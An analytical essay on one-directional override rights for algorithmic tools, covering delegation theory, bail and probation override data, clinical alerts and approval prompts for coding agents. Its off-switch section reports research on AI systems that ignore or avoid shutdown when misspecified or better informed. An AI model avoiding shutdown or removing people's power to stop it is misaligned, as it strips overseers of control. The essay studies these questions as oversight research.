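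Other work also favours simple limits when the bias is unknown. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a single cap for all agents is optimal when the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors hurt her disproportionately. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) finds that an unbroken range of permitted actions is always the safest choice when actions lie on one scale. Spending lies on one scale, but most of a coding agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, are not larger or smaller amounts of the same thing. The theory therefore supports a budget cap more directly than a list of forbidden commands.

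### When it costs something to disagree

A person with an unrestricted right to override may still use it in only one direction if overriding in the other is risky for them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker, such as a judge, who sees a recommendation and also has private information. The recommendation informs the judge but also becomes a reference point, so a mistake made against it hurts the judge more than the same mistake made in line with it.

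Without a reference point, the judge should intervene above the usual threshold probability of 1/(1 + *r*), where a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *r*. Now add a personal penalty *D* for a miss that follows the rejection of advice to intervene, and a penalty *F* for a false alarm that follows the rejection of advice not to. The thresholds become:

- after advice to intervene, 1/(1 + *r* + *D*);
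- after advice not to intervene, (1 + *F*)/(1 + *r* + *F*).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%. Suppose that *D* is 15 and *F* is zero. When the tool advises detention, the judge will release the person only if the risk is 5% or less. When the tool advises release, the judge still detains anyone above 20%, as the designer would want. The law lets the judge depart from the advice in both cases, but the judge freely changes release to detention and hardly ever does the reverse. In practice, this is close to a raise-only right.

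McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons to expect *D* to be larger than *F*. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and a judge's needless detentions usually stay hidden. The EDPS likewise reports that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right.

They also derive such penalties from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But loss aversion does not by itself make the right one-sided. If losses count double, the threshold falls to 11% after advice to intervene and rises to 33% after advice not to. In odds, the threshold halves in the first case and doubles in the second, so the judge defers equally to both kinds of advice. Only unequal blame makes it harder to override in one direction than the other. An agency can therefore change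 the effective right without rewriting the rule, by changing which mistakes it investigates.

The model also includes a fixed burden for disagreeing, such as writing a justification, which the judge bears whether or not the decision proves right. If the judge minds the paperwork more than a false alarm, the judge will follow advice to intervene even when certain that it is wrong, so an unequal burden can have the same effect as a ban on overriding that advice.

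A judge who follows the advice too closely makes too little use of their own knowledge, and in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers either reduce how often the tool gives the recommendation that people are afraid to reject or have it withhold advice in borderline cases. If the judge weighs the two errors differently from the designer, however, deference may improve decisions, for much the same reason that a floor helps with a lenient officer.

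This argument is theoretical, and the penalties are assumptions. If its prediction is right, reviewers who are formally allowed to change decisions in either direction will raise many and lower few. Override records can be used to check whether they do.

### The off-switch game

A person's right to stop a machine also depends on whether the machine leaves the off switch usable. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when a machine would gain by leaving it usable. In their model, a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its proposed action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human's right is one-sided because they can stop the action but not order a different one.

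Suppose the action has a 70% chance of helping the human by 10 units and a 30% chance of harming them by 10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (7 − 3), and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and stops only the harmful one, waiting is worth 7. In general, if *U* is the action's value to the human, the gain from waiting is

mean(max(*U*, 0)) − max(mean(*U*), 0).

The robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot keeps the switch usable because the human's decision gives it information, so it gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain how the action would turn out.

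The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability *x* in either case, waiting is worth 7 − 10*x*, so the robot does better to act at once when *x* exceeds 30%. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that its action will help, and is only 5% for a robot that is 95% sure.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that the result also fails if programmers give the system a mistaken model of human preferences. The system may then treat an instruction to shut down as uninformative and ignore it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) considered a robot that has information the human lacks. Even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goals, the robot's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown, because the human might stop an action that the robot knows to be good. Aghion and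 Tirole described the same problem, but here the better-informed party can also take away the formal right.

The most demanding assumption is that the robot has the same goals as the human. The game does not explain why a real system would, so it supports designing machines to be uncertain about human preferences, but not relying on them to cooperate. If a machine lets a human switch it off only because it calculates that this is beneficial, the human has at most formal authority.

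### Legitimacy and blame

An override right that nobody can use well may be worse than none if it makes a bad tool acceptable. Ben Green (2022) argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 such policies. According to Green, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting a tool's errors. Green also argued that the policies still let governments adopt faulty or controversial tools, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person with the final say. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

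The EDPS gives an example in which the overseers lacked even formal authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Oversight can also shift blame onto a person who had little control over the system that failed. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes over the design of the automation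 and controls.

One-sided override rights affect which errors an officer can fairly be blamed for. Under a raise-only rule, the officer can fairly be blamed for a miss, which they had the power to prevent, but not for a false alarm that the tool produced. This gives the officer a motive to raise too often. An officer who may override in both directions but is afraid to override downward answers for both errors, including false alarms that would have been dangerous for them to correct. An explicit restriction is more transparent in this respect because it shows that whoever set the rule is responsible for those false alarms.

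### The case for less discretion

Many psychologists would argue that people should have less discretion because they use it badly. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and human behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

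Part of the advantage is consistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a person's answer varies with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Goldberg (1970) built formulas that imitated individual clinicians' diagnoses, and these were usually more accurate than the clinicians themselves. The formulas used no additional information and differed mainly in applying the clinician's own policy every time. Consistency also matters to the people whom officials assess, since two people with the same record should not get different results from different officers. However, a formula that gets a case wrong will also get every identical case wrong.

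In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula predicts that someone will go out, and Meehl agreed that anyone who learns the person has broken a leg should overrule it. But a broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home, and few of the reasons people give for exceptions have all three features. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

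The rarity of real broken legs explains much of this. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain one, and that a reviewer spots 9 of them. The reviewer also wrongly sees a broken leg in 5% of the other 990 cases, or about 50. If the formula is right in 90% of those, the reviewer corrects about 14 decisions in total and spoils about 45. The overrides do more good than harm only if the reviewer wrongly sees a broken leg in fewer than about 1.1% of ordinary cases.

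Green and Meehl draw different conclusions from similar evidence about human judgement. Meehl treats it as a reason to let the formula decide, while Green argues from it that human oversight can't excuse a poor formula. The two positions are compatible. If reviewers can't pick out a tool's errors, an agency has to show that the tool is good enough to use without review. If the agency can't show this, restricting the reviewers does not help.

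The poor record of human exceptions suggests restricting the grounds for overrides rather than allowing them in only one direction, because people can imagine reasons for leniency as easily as reasons for alarm. An agency could let officers raise or lower a risk level, but only for listed facts that a colleague can check, such as a hospital record showing that a high-risk offender can no longer walk.

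## Controlled experiments on blocking, advising and approving

A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals measured the effect of making an override available but laborious. It concerned prescriptions of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Prescribing software normally responds with a soft stop, a warning that the clinician can dismiss, but clinicians see so many warnings that they ignore most of them. A hard stop is a block that the clinician can't dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial's "nearly hard" stop, which blocked the order unless the clinician used an override procedure that Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, calls "deliberately inconvenient".

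The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, an attempt to combine the drugs triggered the block. A clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, an option used only seven times. For the other group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the clinician to point out the risk. The trial therefore compared requiring the clinician to make the call with requiring the pharmacist to make it.

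The block fired 194 times, and would have fired 148 times in the other group. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened 57% of the time with the block and 13.5% of the time without it. Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians who faced the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but in the raw figures 88% is the reduction in the odds of reordering. The reordering rate was half as high with the block, at 43% compared with 86.5%. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily less well, though the two groups still differed at the end.

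The block also disrupted treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it as a preventive measure did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. None of them came to harm, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the other group.

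The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. The alert prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case it directed the clinician to the pharmacy. It had no such exception for warfarin, which clinicians were to start only after stopping the antibiotic.

If the clinicians had responded as the other group did, they would have held back about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 more orders, or 21 for each disrupted treatment. The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so the ratio may be closer to six to one when counted by patient. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds the block prevented, which the researchers did not measure. They checked for delays every month, so the board saw the harm from false alarms but had no figure for the harm from misses. Strom and Schinnar say it is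 unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

### Advising a judge

Advice puts much less pressure on the person who receives it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges mainly choose between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Cash bail is the greater intervention. Judges may depart from the recommendation in either direction.

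From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly chose half of the county's first hearings after arrest and supplied the PSA's output only in those. They also calculated the recommendation for the other hearings, which shows how often judges agreed with advice they never saw. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the interim data:

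| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 510 | 543 |
| Both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool for cash bail, judge for release | 195 | 162 |
| Tool for release, judge for cash bail | 89 | 70 |

Seeing the tool's advice reduced judges' disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. Judges who saw the advice rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for release. This looks like the opposite of what theory predicts, which is that officials who fear blame will often override toward harsher decisions and rarely toward more lenient ones. But override rates also depend on how harsh the tool is compared with the judge, so they can't show whether judges are afraid to reject its advice.

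In the trial, seeing the tool's advice increased judges' use of cash bail from 43% to 52% when the tool recommended it, and reduced it from 15% to 11% when the tool recommended release. The odds of cash bail changed by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction, so there is no sign that judges found harsh advice harder to reject than lenient advice. However, there were too few cases to rule out a moderate difference.

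In a sister trial in four Utah counties, by contrast, judges who disagreed with the tool were mostly harsher than it recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges who saw the advice set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46% of all cases, and released people against the recommendation in under 6%. Without the advice, the figures were 53% and 5%. The advice again reduced disagreement by about six percentage points, but this time by making judges more lenient. The Utah judges may have been harsher partly because they decided from paper files that included the arresting officer's sworn statement, with no hearing and no argument from the defence. Local habits could also explain it.

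The table below estimates the effects that one-sided rights would have had in the two trials. It uses the cases in which judges did not see the advice, and assumes that they would have judged each case the same way under any right.

| Share of cases with cash bail | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 36% | 34% |
| Judge alone, or with a two-way override | 25% | 82% |
| Raise-only judge | 46% | 87% |
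| Lower-only judge | 16% | 29% |

A raise-only right would have nearly doubled the use of cash bail in Dane County but hardly changed it in Utah, where a lower-only right would have reduced it by almost two-thirds. The tool recommends cash bail or stricter conditions about equally often in both places, so to predict the effect of a one-sided right, an agency has to know how its own officials would decide as well as how the tool scores cases.

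Measuring whether the advice improved decisions is harder, because unnecessary cash bail usually can't be observed. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this with the trial's random assignment, which should give both halves about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the advice release fewer of these people, they must be setting unnecessary cash bail for more of them. This lets the researchers measure the change in each kind of error without knowing the total.

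Seeing the tool's advice made no significant difference to judges' errors about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, and it did not make them better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. For violent crime, judges without the tool did better than the tool alone as long as a miss was less than about 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the data do not show which was better. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a community considers the misconduct very harmful.

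The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people in the group with the PSA were arrested for or charged with new offences, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The number of days in jail did not change significantly.

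Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in this county, and bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a judge with perfect foresight could have prevented little misconduct by choosing between signature bonds and cash bail. A better override rule could still have kept people who could not pay bail from spending unnecessary time in jail.

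The Dane County result is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on such tools and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Advice can also affect decisions in only one direction. In a child protection agency in the western United States, a computer fault let staff see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this fault to compare decisions made with and without the score, across about 130,000 observations. Seeing the score led staff to take up fewer low-risk reports but made no difference for higher-risk ones, and the effect faded over time.

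### Adjusting the output and narrowing the options

People who are free to ignore an algorithm often do so after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were rewarded for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes people could make.

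A small right to adjust an algorithm's forecasts can reduce overall error by getting more people to use the algorithm. Suppose that the algorithm's forecasts are off by 10 points on average and people's own by 15, and that half the people reject an algorithm they can't change. The average error is then 12.5 points. If people may move each forecast by up to one point, they can raise the algorithm's average error to at most 11. The right to adjust therefore lowers the overall average error if more than 62.5% of people then use the algorithm, even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse.

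This supports giving people some control but provides little evidence about which direction they should be able to adjust in, because the studies did not compare a right to adjust upwards with a right to adjust downwards. A police officer who mostly thinks the scores are too high would gain little sense of control from a right to raise them. The participants could also reject the algorithm outright, whereas a Spanish police officer has to work with the computed level.

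Software can also restrict people to the options it rates highly enough. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a game in which players fight a wildfire by selecting burning tiles on a map. An AI scores each possible move from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the system removes every move that scores more than a set gap below the best. If the gap is 0.1 and three moves score 1, 0.95 and 0.6, the player may choose either of the first two. With a gap of 0 only the top-rated move remains, and with a gap of 1 the player can choose any move. The system also adds a small random bonus to the scores of the lower-rated moves, which makes it easier to find the best gap by trial and error.

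The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. With the system's help, they did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. The gain over the AI is small but notable, because the AI was far better than the unaided players. People evidently added something useful once the system had removed their worst options.

A raise-only right also removes options, but it always removes those below the tool's output, however close the decision was. Under Straitouri and colleagues' method, the player gets more freedom when the AI rates several options almost equally. A risk tool could similarly let an officer lower a level only if the score was close to the boundary between two levels. The researchers also chose the permitted gap by measuring results, which is easy in a game that keeps score but much harder for a police force.

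Narrowing the options can leave people with no real choice. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) asked 274 people to watch videos from a delivery drone and choose an action when it got into trouble. Everyone saw six actions, but the system let them select one, two, four or all six. In the nine scenarios that counted towards accuracy, one action would save the drone, and the system always let people select it.

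People with one selectable action naturally made the most accurate decisions. They also felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. These differences grew over the session. In the main comparison, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options, so reducing the choice from six actions to two had no clear benefit. Within those three groups, people who felt more autonomous were more accurate, but this is a correlation, and doing well may have made them feel more in control.

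The AI in this experiment was always right, so its users lost nothing by being unable to overrule it. When a system can make mistakes, a person with only one option, such as the Spanish officer whose tool outputs "extreme", can't correct any of them.

### Approving an agent's commands

With approval prompts, nothing goes ahead until the person agrees, so in principle the person has more control than in any of the previous experiments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how well people and the company's reviewer model used this control. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command,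 which did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the model blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that the model allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| Who blocked the command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
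| Both | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the model | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the person | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

If an objection from either the tester or the model stops a command, as with a raise-only right for the person, the two together block 943 commands (89.6%), 6 more than the model alone. If both must object, as with a lower-only right, they block 137 (13.0%), slightly fewer than the testers alone.

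People caught six of the 116 commands that the model let through. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the model's. The commands that got past the model seem to have been harder than average for people as well.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed the same. Late in a session, a rule that blocks a command only when both the person and the model object could therefore stop at most about 5% of dangerous commands, while a rule that blocks when either objects would still stop at least 89%. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers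 who reach 50 prompts may differ from the rest, for example by clicking more quickly.

The calculation for the lower-only right is probably too pessimistic. Testers never saw the model's verdict. Someone who learns that a safety check has blocked a command may look at it more carefully before allowing it, or may be annoyed by the interruption and allow it anyway. The experiment can't show which reaction is more likely. This matters in practice because Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after the model has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session.

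The test environment may also have made people careless, since none of the testers' own files were at risk and some may have assumed that a company would not let a study damage anything. Anthropic's figures suggest that the problem also occurs in ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, however, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may be more willing to disagree about the direction of the work than about individual commands, which come up much more often and are harder to judge.

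More seriously, the test included no safe commands, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even a low false alarm rate can matter when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the model wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones, it blocks about 112 safe commands for every dangerous one it catches. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken. Without that number, nobody can work out how harmful a missed command must be to justify the model's extra blocks. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the results to support making the reviewer model the default.

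### Random assignment to one-sided rights

These experiments suggest that the effort of overriding matters more than the formal right to override. The hospital block increased the share of desired responses by 44 percentage points, whereas seeing the PSA's advice increased agreement with it by about six points in both trials. Clinicians could legally get past the block, just as judges could reject the advice, but the settings are too different for a precise comparison. Repetition also weakened three of the safeguards. Clinicians reordered blocked drugs more often as the months passed, child protection staff responded less to the risk score, and software testers approved more dangerous commands. An agency that tests an override design for only a week may therefore get a misleading result.

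None of these studies randomly assigned people to raise-only, lower-only and two-way rights on the same task. Straitouri and colleagues came closest by varying how many options people had, but those options were not ordered from less to more intervention.

Such an experiment would need cases with known answers, so that researchers could count misses and false alarms in every group. Recorded agent commands or old medical scans would suit this better than bail decisions. Everyone would see the tool's output, and a fourth group would give opinions with no power to change it. Researchers could apply each override rule to the fourth group's opinions to calculate the results expected if having the right did not affect people's judgement. Any difference between those and the actual results would show how the right changes behaviour. People who can only raise a decision might do so too readily because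 it is their only way to contribute, or they might stop reading high-scoring cases because they can do little about them.

A moderately sized experiment would be enough. Each group would need to judge about 700 harmless cases to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in the false alarm rate from 10% to 15%, or more if each person judged many of them. Sessions should run well past 50 cases, since Anthropic's testers had become much less careful by then.

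## Override records in bail, detention, probation and child protection

Records from US federal probation closely fit the prediction that officials who fear blame will raise many risk levels and lower few. Federal probation officers supervise people who have left prison or are serving a sentence in the community, and score each person with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The PCRA turns 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use, into a score from 0 to 18 and one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. An officer may raise or lower the level, but a supervisor must approve changes in either direction.

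Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten examined 58,524 first risk assessments from 2012 and 2013 in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016). Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and only about 2% of the overrides lowered the risk level. Some imbalance is unavoidable because officers can't lower a level that is already the lowest. But they raised 9.8% of the levels they could have raised and lowered only 0.25% of those they could have lowered, a ratio of about 40 to 1. Of the 3,356 people who scored high, officers moved six to a lower level.

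Federal policy accounts for about half of the overrides, because it recommended placing people convicted of sex offences at the high level until an officer had investigated them thoroughly. But officers also made 1,711 overrides at their own discretion, and about 95% of these raised the level too. Officers could also lower the level, and a discretionary override needs a written justification in either direction.

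Ontario's records look similar. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers 40,539 people assessed with the LSI-OR, the province's version of a widely used tool for predicting reoffending. Assessors overrode 15.4% of the results, raising the risk level for about 5,900 people (94.1% of overrides) and lowering it for about 370.

Assessors sometimes lower risk levels more often than they raise them. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a larger follow-up to the federal study, describes a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which assessors lowered the level in 144 of 237 overrides (Guay and Parent, 2018).

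| Records | People assessed | Share overridden | Overrides that raised the level | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2012–13 | 58,524 | 9.4% | 98% | Rearrests matched the original levels |
| US federal, 2012–17 | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |

The last row shows that overrides can weaken prediction even when most of them are lenient. A rule that barred only upward overrides would not have helped those assessors.

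### Testing overrides against rearrests

The simplest test of an override compares people whom the tool scored alike. If officers know something that the tool does not, the people they raise should reoffend more often than people at the same original level whom they left alone. In the 2012–13 federal data, the shares arrested within 12 months were:

| Original level | Officer left the level unchanged | Officer raised it to high |
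|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | n/a |

On this evidence, officers could not tell which people were more dangerous than their scores indicated. The result is nearly the same for arrests for violent offences, including sexual assault. Among people who scored low, 0.6% of each group were arrested for such offences.

Closer supervision may have prevented the offences that would have proved the officers right. People whom officers raised from low to high had 3.1 contacts a month with their officer or with people who knew them, compared with 1.1 for those left at low, and far more of them received treatment. But people originally scored as high had 3.3 contacts a month, and 32% of them were rearrested within a year, so contact at that rate clearly does not reduce a 32% risk to 4%. A smaller effect is harder to rule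 out, though it would have to offset the extra risk almost exactly in all three groups.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* answers the same objection less convincingly. It points out that the overall rearrest rate among people with overrides is 15.0% whether one groups them by original or adjusted level. The two rates have to match because both groupings contain the same people, so the match is not evidence of whether supervision worked.

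The follow-up also tests how well each set of levels ranks people, using the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person whom police rearrested within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person whom they did not, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. Among the 27,480 people with overrides, the AUC was 0.67 for the PCRA's original levels and 0.56 for the levels after the overrides.

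Most of that fall comes from the policy on sex offences. It put 93% of the people it affected at the high level, so the levels barely distinguished between them, and AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Discretionary overrides lowered AUC less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

The AUC does not weight errors by how serious they are. An agency might accept less accurate ranking because it considers a missed sexual offence much worse than needless supervision, but it would still have to justify the amount of needless supervision. Of the people whom officers raised from low at their own discretion, 7.4% were rearrested within two years. Even if closer supervision could have prevented all of those offences, officers would have supervised about 12 people needlessly for each person kept from reoffending.

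Officers' written reasons suggest why their discretion added so little. More than half concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as drug use and criminal history. Officers who cite these are either counting the same fact twice or saying that the tool gives it too little weight. Other reasons concerned workload. A person on electronic monitoring takes more of an officer's time, so the officer assigns a level that allows for it. Such an override isn't a prediction, and testing it as one will wrongly make it look inaccurate. Recording the extra work separately would be better than changing the risk level.

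Officers rarely lowered a risk level, but they may have been more accurate when they did. In the earlier data, they moved 82 people from moderate to low/moderate or from low/moderate to low. Six of them were arrested within a year, compared with about 11 expected from the arrest rates for their original levels. The difference could be chance, but it is consistent with officers lowering a level only when they have an unusually good reason.

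Several of the people who ran these studies had a stake in the tools. All three researchers on the first federal study and two of the four on the second worked for the office that administers federal probation, and one of the Ontario researchers received royalties from a related tool. These interests are a reason to want independent checks, although the arrest figures are simple enough that it's hard to see how the interests could have produced them.

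Even so, *Risk Assessment Overrides* does not recommend banning overrides. Officers who can't override might supervise low-risk people closely anyway, or adjust their answers on the form until it gives the level they want. Either would be harder to detect than an override. The federal system instead changed its policy on sex offences, so officers now wait for a full background investigation before assigning a level.

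### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Since June 2011, Kentucky has tried to make its judges more lenient through House Bill 463, which recommends that they release people with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. About 90% of cases qualify, but before the law judges had released people on these terms in only 32% of cases. Judges can easily reject the recommendation. They hear about the case from a court officer by phone, take a few minutes to decide, and can give a reason as short as "flight risk".

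Judges could already ask for the risk level before the law, and the law did not change how officers calculated it. The law added recommendations for low- and moderate-risk cases only. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of information. Releases without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar increase among high-risk cases. This suggests that the recommendations influenced judges beyond informing them of the risk level.

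The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase may come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright addressed this by comparing cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation to release and a score of 14 did not. Before the law, people just below the boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these people had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is large, given that only 16% of people scoring 14 were released without money bail. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions near the boundary by 30% to 40%.

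Albright attributes the change to how blame is shared. A judge who releases someone without a recommendation takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but a judge who followed the recommendation shares it with the legislature. McLaughlin and Spiess include this penalty for contradicting advice in their model, and Kentucky is the best evidence so far that it affects real decisions. Kentucky also suggests that a state can make decisions in one direction easier without forbidding those in the other. However, judges still required money or refused release in more than half of the cases in which the law recommended otherwise.

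The effect also faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of the increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames the political pressure judges face to win and keep their jobs. Kentucky elects its judges, so this pressure may well explain why they released fewer people than the law recommended. It explains the decline less well, since they faced elections before the reform too.

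Judges may have other reasons to limit their reliance on a risk score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) considers their concern for legitimacy, which can suffer when a score misrepresents someone's risk. A judge with that concern might reject both harsh and lenient advice.

Albright found that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that an earlier version of Albright's work attributed the growing racial gap both to this difference in overrides and to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more.

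The second cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats all defendants alike. Suppose judges follow the recommendation 70% of the time in one county and 40% in another. If 80% of the white defendants live in the first county and 80% of the Black defendants in the second, 64% of white defendants benefit from the recommendation but only 46% of Black defendants do. Auditing each judge separately would not reveal this gap.

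Overrides can fall more heavily on white people than on Black people. In the 2012–13 federal probation data, officers overrode the assigned level for 11.1% of white people and 6.4% of Black people, nearly always raising it. Most of the difference came from overrides that policy called for, on the grounds of sex offences and other listed factors. Discretionary overrides were about equally common, at 3.1% for white people and 2.8% for Black people. To learn whom its override rule burdens, an agency therefore has to separate policy overrides from discretionary ones.

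### Tools that recommend in one direction

Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment can only recommend sentences more lenient than those the state's guidelines suggest. It applies to people convicted of certain drug and property offences for whom the guidelines suggest jail or prison. The tool recommends an alternative, such as probation, for people with low scores. Otherwise it makes no recommendation and the guidelines stand. Judges may depart from either the tool's recommendation or the guidelines. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) discuss how far Virginia's judges rely on the tool and whether this depends on the treatment available to the people they sentence.

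Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, an economist, studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). They found that the scores shortened sentences for people rated low-risk, as the state intended, but lengthened them for people rated high-risk. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

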